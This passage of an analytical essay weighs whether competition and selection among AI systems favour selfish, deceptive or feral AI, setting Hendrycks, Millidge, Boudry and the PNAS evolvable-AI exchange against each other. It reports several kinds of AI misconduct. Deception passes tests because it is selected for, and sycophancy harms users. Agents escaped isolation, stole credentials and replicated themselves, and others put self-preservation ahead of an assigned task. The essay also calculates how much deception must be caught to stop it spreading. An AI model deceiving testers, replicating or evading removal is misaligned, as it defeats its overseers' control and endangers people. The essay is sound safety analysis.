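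The farmers may care about clean water throughout, but in another example selection replaces those who hold the value. The first rats on an island full of food have time to make art, but once the island is crowded, rats that spend all their time on food and breeding replace them. *Notes From Moloch* quotes the general rule from the essay. When one competitor gains by sacrificing a shared value, the others must sacrifice it too or lose their place, and they all end up in the same relative position as before but without the value.

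An enforced pact that covered every farmer would save the lake. A farmer gains $299 a month by disconnecting his filter, so if inspectors catch one offender in ten, a fine of $3,000 is just enough to deter him. The rats would have to limit births, which is harder because the rats that ignore the limit leave the most descendants.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that niceness can win if people are even slightly unselfish, say 95% selfish. On the simplest reading, that wouldn't be enough at the lake. Steve's decision costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total. If he values their losses at 5% of his own, they count for about $50, which is less than his gain of $299. He would have to value them at about 30% to leave his filter on.

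### Variety under competition

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a December 2025 keynote, Millidge (2026) argues that harsh competition can't destroy all human values, because it produced them. He considers a world with perhaps trillions of competing AIs, none of which can take over.

Plankton already live under such pressure. The ocean contains a huge variety of them, even though they float in much the same water and need the same sunlight, so one might expect a single best kind to have replaced the rest. Millidge gives several reasons for this variety. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns, and an organism with a limited energy budget can't be the best at everything. Each species that spreads also creates opportunities for others, such as parasites and predators.

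The last of these leads to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Suppose that minds meet in pairs, and that traders share the gains from a deal while raiders take what they can. The table shows what the mind in each row earns from a meeting:

| | Meets a trader | Meets a raider |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | 3 | 1 |
| Raider | 4 | 0 |

If 10% of minds are raiders, a raider earns 3.6 per meeting on average and a trader earns 2.8, so raiders spread. If 90% are raiders, they mostly meet each other and earn 0.4, while traders earn 1.2, so traders spread. The population settles at half raiders and half traders, where both earn 2.

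Traders and raiders therefore both persist, and everyone earns less than the 3 they would get if everyone traded. Frequency-dependent selection preserves variety whether or not the variety is good. It also wouldn't help the sociable mind in the one-point example, because its free evenings put it at the same disadvantage however many other minds take them. Millidge doesn't claim that plankton have values, so their diversity shows only that competition doesn't have to make everything the same.

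### What the drives are for

His argument about values starts from problems that any society of agents would face. Agents that help each other in bad times survive better than loners, and affection leads them to help. Agents that learn by trial and error have to try new things, and play and curiosity make them want to. Envy helps stop any agent from becoming powerful enough to ignore the others.

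Anger solves a problem for the fish farmers. Suppose policing Mike would cost one farmer $5 a month. Each farmer gains only $1 a month from a cleaner lake, so one who looks only at his own profit will leave the job to somebody else. A furious farmer pays the $5, and 998 others benefit. Calm farmers could get the same result if each paid half a cent, but somebody would have to make them all pay.

Millidge thinks societies developed more abstract values, such as justice and duty, out of these drives and taught those values to each generation. He counts liberalism among them, since it lets people who disagree work together, and he notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Language models already understand these values well because people have written so much about them. He takes this as a reason to think that teaching AI systems these values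 would be easier than giving them a copy of human instincts.

This argument rests on evolutionary history, without experiments or simulations. Still, anyone who says that competition always destroys such drives has to explain where the drives came from. But competition might not produce them again. One commenter on the talk suggests that evolution could have made tool-using social omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

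Millidge points out that pets and other mammals also show affection and play. But mammals inherited much of their brains from common ancestors, so they are not independent cases. Ants, which are much more distant relatives, cooperate closely without anything people would recognise as friendship.

Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about slack, the spare resources that let an agent do things that don't help it compete. He thinks slack mostly lets traits drift at random, usually for the worse. A commenter agreed but added that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness either. Millidge accepted this and claimed only that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution.

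### Whether AIs would meet the conditions

According to Millidge, cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and he isn't sure that AIs would meet them.

Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain its strongest member. An agent can be more powerful than any other without being more powerful than all the others together. But an AI could close that gap by using new chips to run more copies of itself, which then go after more chips. One commenter compares this to a horde of zombies. Suppose one AI has 10% of all computing hardware and many small ones have the rest. If the ratio of its hardware to theirs grows by 10% a year, it will have more than all of them combined after about 23 years, so they have to act before then.

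Cooperation also requires gains from trade. People want many different things at different times, so they can nearly always find something to exchange. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to offer each other, though they could still trade if one had steel and the other had energy. If their goals were exactly opposed, they would have nothing to gain from cooperating, however well they understood each other.

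Cheating has to be possible as well, because many human values exist to prevent it. If AIs can read each other's code and thoughts, deception might be almost impossible. Millidge thinks this could be a good world to live in, but anger at cheats would no longer have a purpose, and neither may much of what people call honour. Preventing deception this way would require AIs to understand the minds they read, which is as uncertain as it was for Bostrom's auditors.

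AIs should be better than people at remembering how others behaved. Millidge notes that people forget what somebody did 60 years ago, whereas an AI could keep track of everyone indefinitely. But copying makes it less clear who has earned a reputation. If a thousand copies are identical, a theft by one is evidence about all of them, which gives them a strong reason to police each other. However, a cheat could alter itself slightly and return under a new name.

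Communication would be easy within a data centre, where AIs might pass their internal states to each other without putting them into words. Over long distances, the speed of light would delay communication. A single mind that filled a shell of machines around the Sun would need minutes for each thought, and one that extended to the nearest star would need years. Distant colonies would therefore have to act alone, on whatever values they had when they left.

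The last condition is that agents can't work out every decision in full. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as summaries of game theory. Theft usually provokes retaliation, and an agent that can't identify the exceptions does best to follow the rule. An AI with enough computing power might calculate each case separately. It might still cooperate, perhaps forever, but only because it kept finding that betrayal wouldn't benefit it yet. But more computing power may not make these calculations easy, because each AI would have to predict others that had also become more powerful.

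### Friendship and calculation

In the comments on Millidge's talk, a reader who is apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that limited computing power does nothing to preserve friendship. According to the commenter, such limits explain why an agent would follow habits without thinking them through each time, but a habit of being friendly for its benefits is still an instrumental drive, whereas real friendship is intrinsic.

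People drop habits easily. As a child, the commenter habitually asked his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as this no longer served him well. Someone who puts on high heels quickly changes the way they have walked for decades. Similarly, an agent that is friendly out of habit would stop being friendly once it noticed that friendliness no longer benefited it. It might betray its allies slightly later than an agent that recalculated the benefits every day, but the commenter wouldn't call either a real friend.

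He makes the same argument about curiosity, play and anger. A capable AI can work out that it should explore or punish cheats, so it doesn't need to want these things for their own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, also argues against assuming that AIs would inevitably have such drives. In a 2026 post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes predicts that unless someone invents new techniques, superintelligent AI will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits from doing so.

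Another commenter thought that affection, curiosity and anger stabilise cooperation, even though there are many ways to build them. But the commenter doubted that AIs would need a recognisable version of any of the three to do well in the environments they are likely to face soon.

If both kinds of agent existed, selection would sometimes favour the real friend and sometimes the calculator. We can see this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 5. In a single round, an agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

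Affection can change this. An agent that values its partner's points at more than two thirds of its own will cooperate with a partner that cooperates, because at two thirds, cooperating is worth $3 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = 5$, the same as defecting. But an agent that values them at more than a quarter of its own will also keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, so an agent with affection but no anger is easy to exploit.

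So suppose that a "friend" cooperates until its partner betrays it, and then never cooperates with that partner again. A "calculator" chooses whatever will earn it the most, and it knows which kind of partner it has. These are the average totals:

| Relationship | Two friends | Two calculators | A calculator and a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten rounds | 30 each | 10 each | Calculator 32, friend 27 |
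| No fixed end, 90% chance of another round | 30 each | Up to 30 each | 30 each |
| No fixed end, 20% chance of another round | 3.75 each | 1.25 each | Calculator 5.25, friend 0.25 |

When there are exactly ten rounds, two calculators know that they will defect in the last one. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. A calculator paired with a friend cooperates for nine rounds and betrays the friend in the tenth. If agents meet at random and a share $p$ of them are friends, a friend earns $27 + 3p$ on average and a calculator earns $10 + 22p$. Friends do better until they make up about 89% of the population, and calculators do better above that. As with the traders and raiders, neither type disappears.

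In a long relationship with no fixed end, calculators behave like friends because betrayal would earn a calculator about 14 points in total, while continued cooperation earns 30. The friend's only advantage is that it doesn't have to calculate. If calculating reduces the calculator's score by a tenth of a point per round, it ends up with 29 points and the friend with 30.

Friends do worst when relationships are short. A calculator betrays a friend when the chance of another round is below one half. When that chance is 20%, calculators earn more than friends in any mixed population whose members meet at random, so they take over, even though two friends would earn three times as much as two calculators.

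If friends can recognise each other and refuse to deal with anyone else, they win even in short relationships. This is perhaps the best case for Millidge's view, since AIs that can read each other's goals could tell real friends from calculators. But that ability would help calculators too. One commenter mentions work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on programs that inspect each other's code and cooperate if they find the other will too. Two such programs could each earn 30 points in ten rounds without any affection. The survival of friendship among such minds may depend on whether it is easier to verify than a commitment written in code.

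Real agents also make mistakes, and a single accidental defection would permanently end the friendship in this example. Millidge recommends forgiving tit-for-tat, in which an agent usually copies its partner's last move but sometimes overlooks a betrayal. He calls this the optimal strategy, but no strategy is best against every opponent. An agent that forgives too often gives calculators a reason to keep betraying it.

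### Cooperation without humans

AIs might become real friends with each other and still leave humans out. One commenter compares AIs to corporations, which have reputations and can make agreements. These abilities are useful, but the commenter doesn't care about a corporation for its own sake and thinks a world of only corporations would be dead. Such a world is close to Bostrom's uninhabited society.

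Another commenter points out that people have learned to cooperate with others of similar power, but that human treatment of other animals "is not encouraging". This fits Millidge's condition about equal power. If AIs become far more capable than people, a coalition of AIs may gain little from including us and face little risk if it doesn't.

Human decency could even make people easier to exploit, because many people, like the friend in the table, will cooperate when it isn't in their interest. A commenter thinks this works well while everyone else is human, but would stop working once selfish agents that copy themselves quickly joined in.

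In his reply to the comments, Millidge accepted much of this. He still thought that many different societies may end up cooperating, but wrote that this "doesn't have to involve humans" and that the resulting values might not be ones we would call good. In the talk, he hoped that if most AIs had values that overlapped with human ones, they would band together against any that didn't. He also suggested connecting brains to computers so that people could take part in AI society directly. This would let people communicate faster, but it wouldn't give them equal power, since a biological brain still couldn't copy itself.

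### Merged minds and internal defectors

AIs might also stop being separate agents. Millidge argues that ancient Egypt never conquered the world, even though each conquest would have provided more soldiers for the next, because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want to be pharaoh and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. Shulman's superorganisms of copies would have this advantage, but AIs that started out with different goals might also merge.

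Suppose a paperclip maximiser owns 99 factories and a staple maximiser owns one, and each spends a tenth of its output on guarding against the other. If they merge into one mind, they no longer need guards, so each can have a ninth more of what it wants. Millidge expects a merged mind to need values that appeal to everyone who joins, perhaps something like liberalism. A commenter replied that the two maximisers could agree on a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples.

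If an AI that wanted paperclips merged with a smaller one that wanted staples, the result would depend on the exact terms. A merged mind that gave each paperclip 99 times as much weight as each staple would never make a staple if both needed the same amount of steel. The smaller AI would therefore have to insist on a fixed share of the steel. Human values might survive a merger in the same way, but their share would depend on how much bargaining power people had when they agreed to it.

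If joining the largest mind is always better than staying outside, the result may be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Millidge thinks this is quite possible and doesn't expect anyone to escape a singleton once it exists. But competition could continue inside it. Some parts might start copying themselves for their own benefit, as cancer cells do, which he calls "mind cancer".

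If nothing stops it, a rogue program that starts with a millionth of the merged mind's hardware and doubles every day will have more than half of the hardware after 19 days. If the mind scans itself once a week, the program grows 128-fold between scans, so each scan must remove more than 99.2% of the copies to keep it from spreading. A scan that misses 1% lets the program grow by 28% a week. The copies that escape go on to multiply, which favours programs that are good at hiding. Animals have had a similar problem with cancer for hundreds of millions of years, and large animals still exist, so a merged mind might be able to control its rogue parts.

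Even a society of AIs that need to cooperate might have little use for human drives. Millidge expects its parts to specialise far more than people do, like liver cells, which work together without affection for each other. He also considers a looser arrangement like that of slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then separate. Minds that merged only for a while would still need to choose partners, remember how they behaved and deal with cheats, so they would have more use for the drives that help people do this.

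## Commercial AI development as natural selection

The cooperating AIs in Millidge's talk don't exist, but companies already copy, modify and discard AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this process is natural selection and will favour systems that spread at people's expense. His critics think the process is more like dog breeding. Both sides rely mainly on argument and analogy, although there are now a few recent events for them to explain.

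### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. A few careful developers couldn't prevent this by building altruistic systems, because other developers' less altruistic systems would outcompete theirs.

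He supports the first claim by going through Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary because their buyers will want different things and set different limits. One company may tell its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. Successors will resemble earlier systems because developers build on whatever worked, including their competitors' work. After Chrome overtook Internet Explorer, for example, Microsoft replaced its browser with one that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

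Some systems will also spread further than others. Accuracy and low cost help a system spread, but so do less welcome traits, even if nobody wants a selfish system. Trainers reward answers they believe are right, so when they are mistaken, they reward a system for telling them what they expect to hear. A system that is deeply integrated into a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. A system that acquires money and influence can do its job better, which encourages more people to adopt it.

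A loosely constrained agent can earn more than one that never breaks the law. Suppose an agent earns $100 on each of 50 deals, and on one of them it could earn another $1,000 by breaking the law, with a 5% chance of being caught and fined $10,000. An agent that never breaks the law earns $5,000, while one that takes the risk earns $5,500 on average. A fine above $20,000 would make the risk unprofitable, so which agents selection favors depends on the law as well as on the agents.

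Competition also leads firms to give agents more freedom. A company might start with detailed instructions for each advertisement and check every result. After a year without problems, it asks for a new campaign and stops checking. Agents with open-ended tasks need access to bank accounts and other AI systems, and eventually the power to hire and fire people. Hendrycks expects the same pressure on armies and governments, because a country that refuses to delegate could fall behind its rivals. Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a popular version of his argument, describes an economy in which even the chief executive's role is largely nominal. By then, people would have little control over which systems get copied.

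Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already reduces control. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems such as AlphaZero taught themselves to play and were much harder to understand, and language models have developed abilities that their developers didn't expect. Developers have evidently accepted less transparency in return for better performance, but this doesn't show that they have selected for selfishness. AlphaZero, for example, doesn't try to keep itself running.

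### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene that made them care for all cubs would soon disappear. An AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish by this definition, even if it only follows its owner's instructions.

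Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since a dishwasher that puts kitchen staff out of work might meet it. To show that people could lose control of their future, Hendrycks needs the stronger claim that selection will favour deception, power-seeking and resistance to being switched off.

Natural selection has also produced altruism, which biologists explain mainly by kinship and reciprocity. Hendrycks argues that such mechanisms are unlikely to protect people from advanced AI and might even backfire. Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, suggests how kinship could do so. Selection favours helping a relative if

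$$r\,b > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ is the cost to the helper, and $r$ is how closely they are related. For full siblings, $r$ is one half. For two identical copies of an AI system, it is 1, so each copy should help the other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. For an AI system and a person it is roughly zero. Kinship would therefore make the copies loyal to each other, possibly against people.

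Reciprocity protects people only while they have something to offer. Hendrycks points out that even selfish humans depend on other humans, whereas AI systems might eventually depend on nobody. Once AI systems were better at every kind of thinking, including people for the sake of variety wouldn't improve decisions either. He compares it to adding toddlers to a jury. But at present people own the data centres and decide which models run on them, so AI systems depend on people completely. The breakdown of reciprocity could explain why people wouldn't regain control after losing it, but Hendrycks has to rely on competition between firms and between countries to explain how they would lose it.

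### AI development as domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They deny that this tells us much, because the conditions are minimal and some processes that meet them are much less Darwinian than others. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which places each evolving population along several dimensions. Commercial AI differs from a typical wild species on most of them:

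| Dimension | Typical wild species | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small and random | Often large, with a purpose |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From any system whose methods developers can copy |
| Foresight | None | Engineers can partly predict what a change will do |
| Choice of survivors | The environment | Developers, customers and regulators |

These differences weaken selection for selfish traits. If engineers can copy a coding method from a rival's model without its bad habits, those habits don't spread with the method. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly distinguishes selection among existing models from processes in which models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, or in which agents direct the search for improvements themselves. Boudry and Friederich also expect that self-improving AI systems might one day direct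 this search, in which case it would still involve foresight, though perhaps not human foresight.

In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry compares current AI development to domestication, which Boudry defines as human control over an animal's reproduction. Dog breeders don't breed from animals that attack people, so most dogs are tame. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals because their breeders wanted that. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them roam around and find their own mates. By this standard, AI systems are more domesticated than cats.

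An animal can have "selfish" genes without being selfish. Genes for fluffy fur spread among poodles because people like fluffy dogs, but this doesn't make a poodle ruthless. Likewise, an AI system might spread because it is obedient. In the Price equation, the covariance between obedience and the number of copies is positive as long as the people choosing between systems prefer obedient ones. Boudry thinks companies, customers and regulators all favor obedience, so much that the systems are annoyingly cautious and eager to please.

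Boudry and Friederich argue that ruthless competition between companies doesn't change this. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, two other risky technologies that companies sell in competitive markets. An airline that skipped repairs to save money would lose customers after a few crashes. But crashes are hard to hide, and a user may never notice that an AI system has given them a flattering answer instead of a correct one. Competition therefore protects customers better from failures they can see than from those they can't.

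Selection for tameness may also favour traits that look like human drives. Customers enjoy talking to a friendly and curious assistant, so developers have a reason to select for those traits. Hendrycks expects some systems to take on human traits because this appeals to our compassion, and thinks governments might then grant them rights, such as a right not to be switched off. Breeding dogs to be affectionate seems to have produced real affection, but it is much less clear whether selecting software in the same way will produce anything more than affectionate text.

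Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AI systems "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, selection would favour those best at staying alive and eliminating rivals. These systems would resist reprogramming much as people resist manipulation. One reader of Boudry's essays adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and rarely bite, because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped AI systems might similarly keep much of their training for a while, but they could go through far more generations than feral dogs before anyone caught them.

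### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution* in the journal PNAS. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major transitions, the rare events that change how evolution itself works. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. The paper suggests that AI capable of evolving could bring about another, a possible "Life 2.0", according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*.

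The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and set the selection criteria, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do neither. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral animals. The paper warns that development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. One of its examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and keeps those that do well. The paper also argues that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, just as viruses are dangerous even though they can't think.

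Boudry replied at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS later published a condensed version as *Domesticated, Not Feral*. He points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps, so it is still a breeder's experiment. He also answers several objections that the PNAS paper raises to the comparison with domestic animals.

The most important objection is that selecting AI systems for intelligence might make them harder to control, whereas selecting cows for milk doesn't have that effect. Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and the best ones are no harder to control than the early ones. He thinks a desire to survive or dominate must come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while an agent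 that can run code and send messages could interfere with the people who supervise it. It might do this without any desire to dominate, simply because interfering helped it finish its task, as in Russell's coffee robot example. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside in their paper, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative. If the argument is right, domestication would protect people less than he expects.

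Another objection is that AI has no single breeder. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and change it. Platforms might then select versions that keep users online, and criminals might select versions good at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders. Because breeders want different things, their choices are less likely to produce a single selfish type. He compares a harmful model to a cigarette, which is addictive because a company designed it to be.

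People direct this process, but that doesn't make it safe. A criminal who wants software that spreads and avoids detection will choose the same traits that blind selection would favour. And when many people independently choose which systems to copy, a bad one is harder to remove, because all of them would have to stop copying it.

### Testing and deception

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even careful breeding can fail, because developers can test only how a system behaves and so may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

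In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers often can't see what is happening inside a model, but notes that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is reassuring about ordinary faults but less so about deception, because a capable AI system, unlike a dog, might know that it is being tested.

They also disagree about whether today's systems deceive anyone. Boudry thinks a model that appears to lie is usually continuing a story, as it does when it declares its love in a romance. A moth's disguise is deceptive because the genes behind it spread when it fools a bird, but he argues that a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools a particular user. Developers also try to remove deceptive behaviour from later versions, so for now such behaviour probably reduces a model's fitness.

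If trainers give higher ratings to a misleading answer, they strengthen a model's tendency to mislead, whether or not the model has any interest in deceiving them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes AI systems that design their successors while people decide how many resources each design receives. If deceiving the evaluators increases a system's fitness beyond what its real ability earns, evolution selects for both ability and deception, even though people still control the selection.

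A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's test score is the sum of its real quality and its skill at misleading the testers, and the two vary independently, each following a bell curve. If quality varies twice as widely as skill at misleading, then choosing the highest-scoring models raises the average score, with four fifths of the gain coming from better quality and one fifth from better misleading. Once the competing models are nearly equal in quality, most of the gain may come from misleading.

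Breeders can prevent this if they catch enough of the deception. Let a deceptive version produce a fraction $g$ more copies than an honest one if it escapes detection, and none if the developer catches it. If the chance of catching it is $k$, deception spreads when $(1-k)(1+g) > 1$, so the developer has to catch more than

$$k^* = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

of the deceptive versions to select for honesty.

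| Advantage from undetected deception | Share that the developer must catch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% |

Domestication can work even if developers' tests miss some deceptive models. But developers have to catch more of them as deception becomes more profitable, and the deception that gets through will increasingly be the kind that tests don't detect.

This kind of selection could be dangerous even if no AI system cared about its own survival. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao go further in the title of their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) list it with works by Hendrycks and Müller's group that warn of uncontrolled evolution in AI. Ramsey and Tao thus separate two claims that Hendrycks treats together,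 that evolutionary AI is dangerous and that selfishness is the reason. Refuting the claim about selfishness may therefore leave the danger in place.

Both sides can cite sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as evidence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that developers select for submissive systems, and it treats sycophancy as a form of submission. Hendrycks predicted that selection for appearing useful would produce the same behaviour. Even a submissive system can seriously harm its user. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reports that some people have become psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions.

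### Precaution and feral software

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle doesn't account for what people lose by avoiding a technology. For example, he thinks that if people had been less afraid of radiation, nuclear power would have prevented tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a stricter rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

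He thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. The PNAS paper compares attempts to remove such systems to the use of antibiotics. Unless a measure eliminates every copy, the survivors will be those best at evading it.

Suppose each clean-up deletes 99.9% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a hardier version, which starts as one copy in a million. Each clean-up then multiplies the ratio of hardy to ordinary copies by 500. If the population recovers between clean-ups, the hardy version makes up about a fifth of it after two and more than 99% after three.

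Boudry still expects people to cope. Virus writers and antivirus companies have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their host species. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt the feral ones, and thinks feral AI would threaten human existence only if one system improved too quickly for anyone to respond. However, parasites usually spare their host species partly because they need hosts. Feral AI would need people to run power stations and make chips, but this would protect us only until machines could do that work. Boudry's plan also needs the AI hunters to be trustworthy, which brings back the problem of testing them.

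The two sides also disagree about a comparison with Covid-19. The PNAS paper asks whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI from the start. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that the routes by which new diseases reach people were already known, and stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified every route in advance, and he expects the same difficulty with feral AI.

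In another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a more practical way to settle how close the danger is. They ask whether a system "can become a lineage", and they list five properties to check. Current AI has all of them to some degree:

| Property | Commercial AI today |
|---|---|
| Replication without help | Usually people start new copies, though agents have copied themselves in tests |
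| Lasting inheritance | New versions can inherit model weights, prompts, memories and tools |
| Variation | Developers retrain models, and some agents rewrite their own prompts and tools |
| Selection | Test results, sales and user ratings affect which versions spread |
| Access to the outside world | Some agents can browse the web, run code and use cloud services |

The table suggests that people can agree about the facts and disagree about the danger because they emphasise different ones. Hendrycks emphasises that inheritance, variation and selection are already present, while Boudry emphasises that people still control most replication.

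### Developers' choices

Developers' decisions about which models to release are among the best evidence that they still control selection, as breeders do. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users had set. OpenAI found an undesirable trait and stopped a model that had it from spreading, as Boudry and Friederich would predict.

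However, shelving a model is a weaker form of selection than refusing to breed from an aggressive dog. OpenAI can still use the data and methods behind GPT-6.1 Astra to train the next model, and some of the causes of Astra's behaviour may remain in them. This kind of selection also works only on faults that tests detect, as they did here.

A policy change at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fits Hendrycks's argument better. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's precautions therefore now depend partly on what its rivals are doing.

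This shows competitive pressure on the breeder, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's later models are more selfish, because a breeder under pressure still chooses which traits to keep. The pressure matters because it could reduce the time that developers spend on testing. If deception raises a model's success by 10%, as in the first row of the detection table, selection works against deception when testers catch 10% of deceptive versions but favors it when they catch only 8%.

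Competition can also encourage better safeguards, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. Boudry cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. Rising scores are good evidence that developers select against the faults they measure, but they can't show whether models are also getting better at passing the tests without behaving better.

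In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole credentials and set up many short-lived working environments. A reader of Boudry's second essay regarded this as a form of self-preservation and replication, and thought it had already refuted him. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test would score them. This looks more like an instrumental aim than an intrinsic drive produced by selection. The incident does show that a developer can lose control of its agents for a few days, and Boudry's argument depends on breeders keeping that control.

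### Tests of self-replication

An AI system can't sustain itself outside human control unless it can copy itself without human help. RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides this ability into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The models of the time succeeded at many individual tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. RepliBench concluded that they were not yet a credible threat. Models have improved a lot since then, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

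Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Pan and colleagues that AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They also cite a May 2026 report by Air and colleagues that language models could break into other computers and copy themselves onto them. Müller and colleagues claim only that these abilities could make an ecosystem scenario possible, not that evolution produced them.

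Such tests measure whether a model can copy itself, but it also matters whether it would. *PropensityBench* (2025) therefore examines how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, including behaviour related to persisting, spreading and gaining influence. An inclination to spread need not be an intrinsic drive. A model that copied itself to finish a long task sooner would still leave more copies behind, and selection could then act on the differences between them.

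A population of escaped AI systems grows only if each copy makes more than one lasting successor, on average, before somebody removes it. If a copy takes five days to set up another and defenders remove it after three, it leaves an average of 0.6 successors and the population dies out. If defenders take ten days, it leaves two and the population grows. The average may also depend on how many copies there are. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff, which would mean that a few escaped agents might die out where a larger group would grow.

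The copies would also have to change as they spread. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses replicate without producing new variants, so selection has no differences to act on. AI agents could produce variants. Rana and Singh describe a recent agent that improved its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. If an agent like that also copied itself, its copies could inherit the changes, and copies that happened to be harder to delete would become more common.

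## Language-model agents in a world where they can starve

An escaped agent would start with the dispositions its training gave it, before selection had acted on any of its copies. A language model is human-derived only in the weaker sense that it learned from human writing, but that writing includes a great deal about staying alive. In August 2025, the artificial-life researchers Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami used a simulation with real language models to test whether learning from such writing affects what models do when they can die. In a later project, *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as showing that agents can put self-preservation ahead of an assigned task when resources are scarce.

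### The grid

The experiment is in the style of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents forage on a grid, but here a language model chooses each agent's actions. Moving one square uses 2 units of energy, staying put or sending a message uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. A food source gives 50 units, which is enough for 25 moves or a third of what an agent needs to reproduce. An agent that runs out of energy dies. It can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take what it has.

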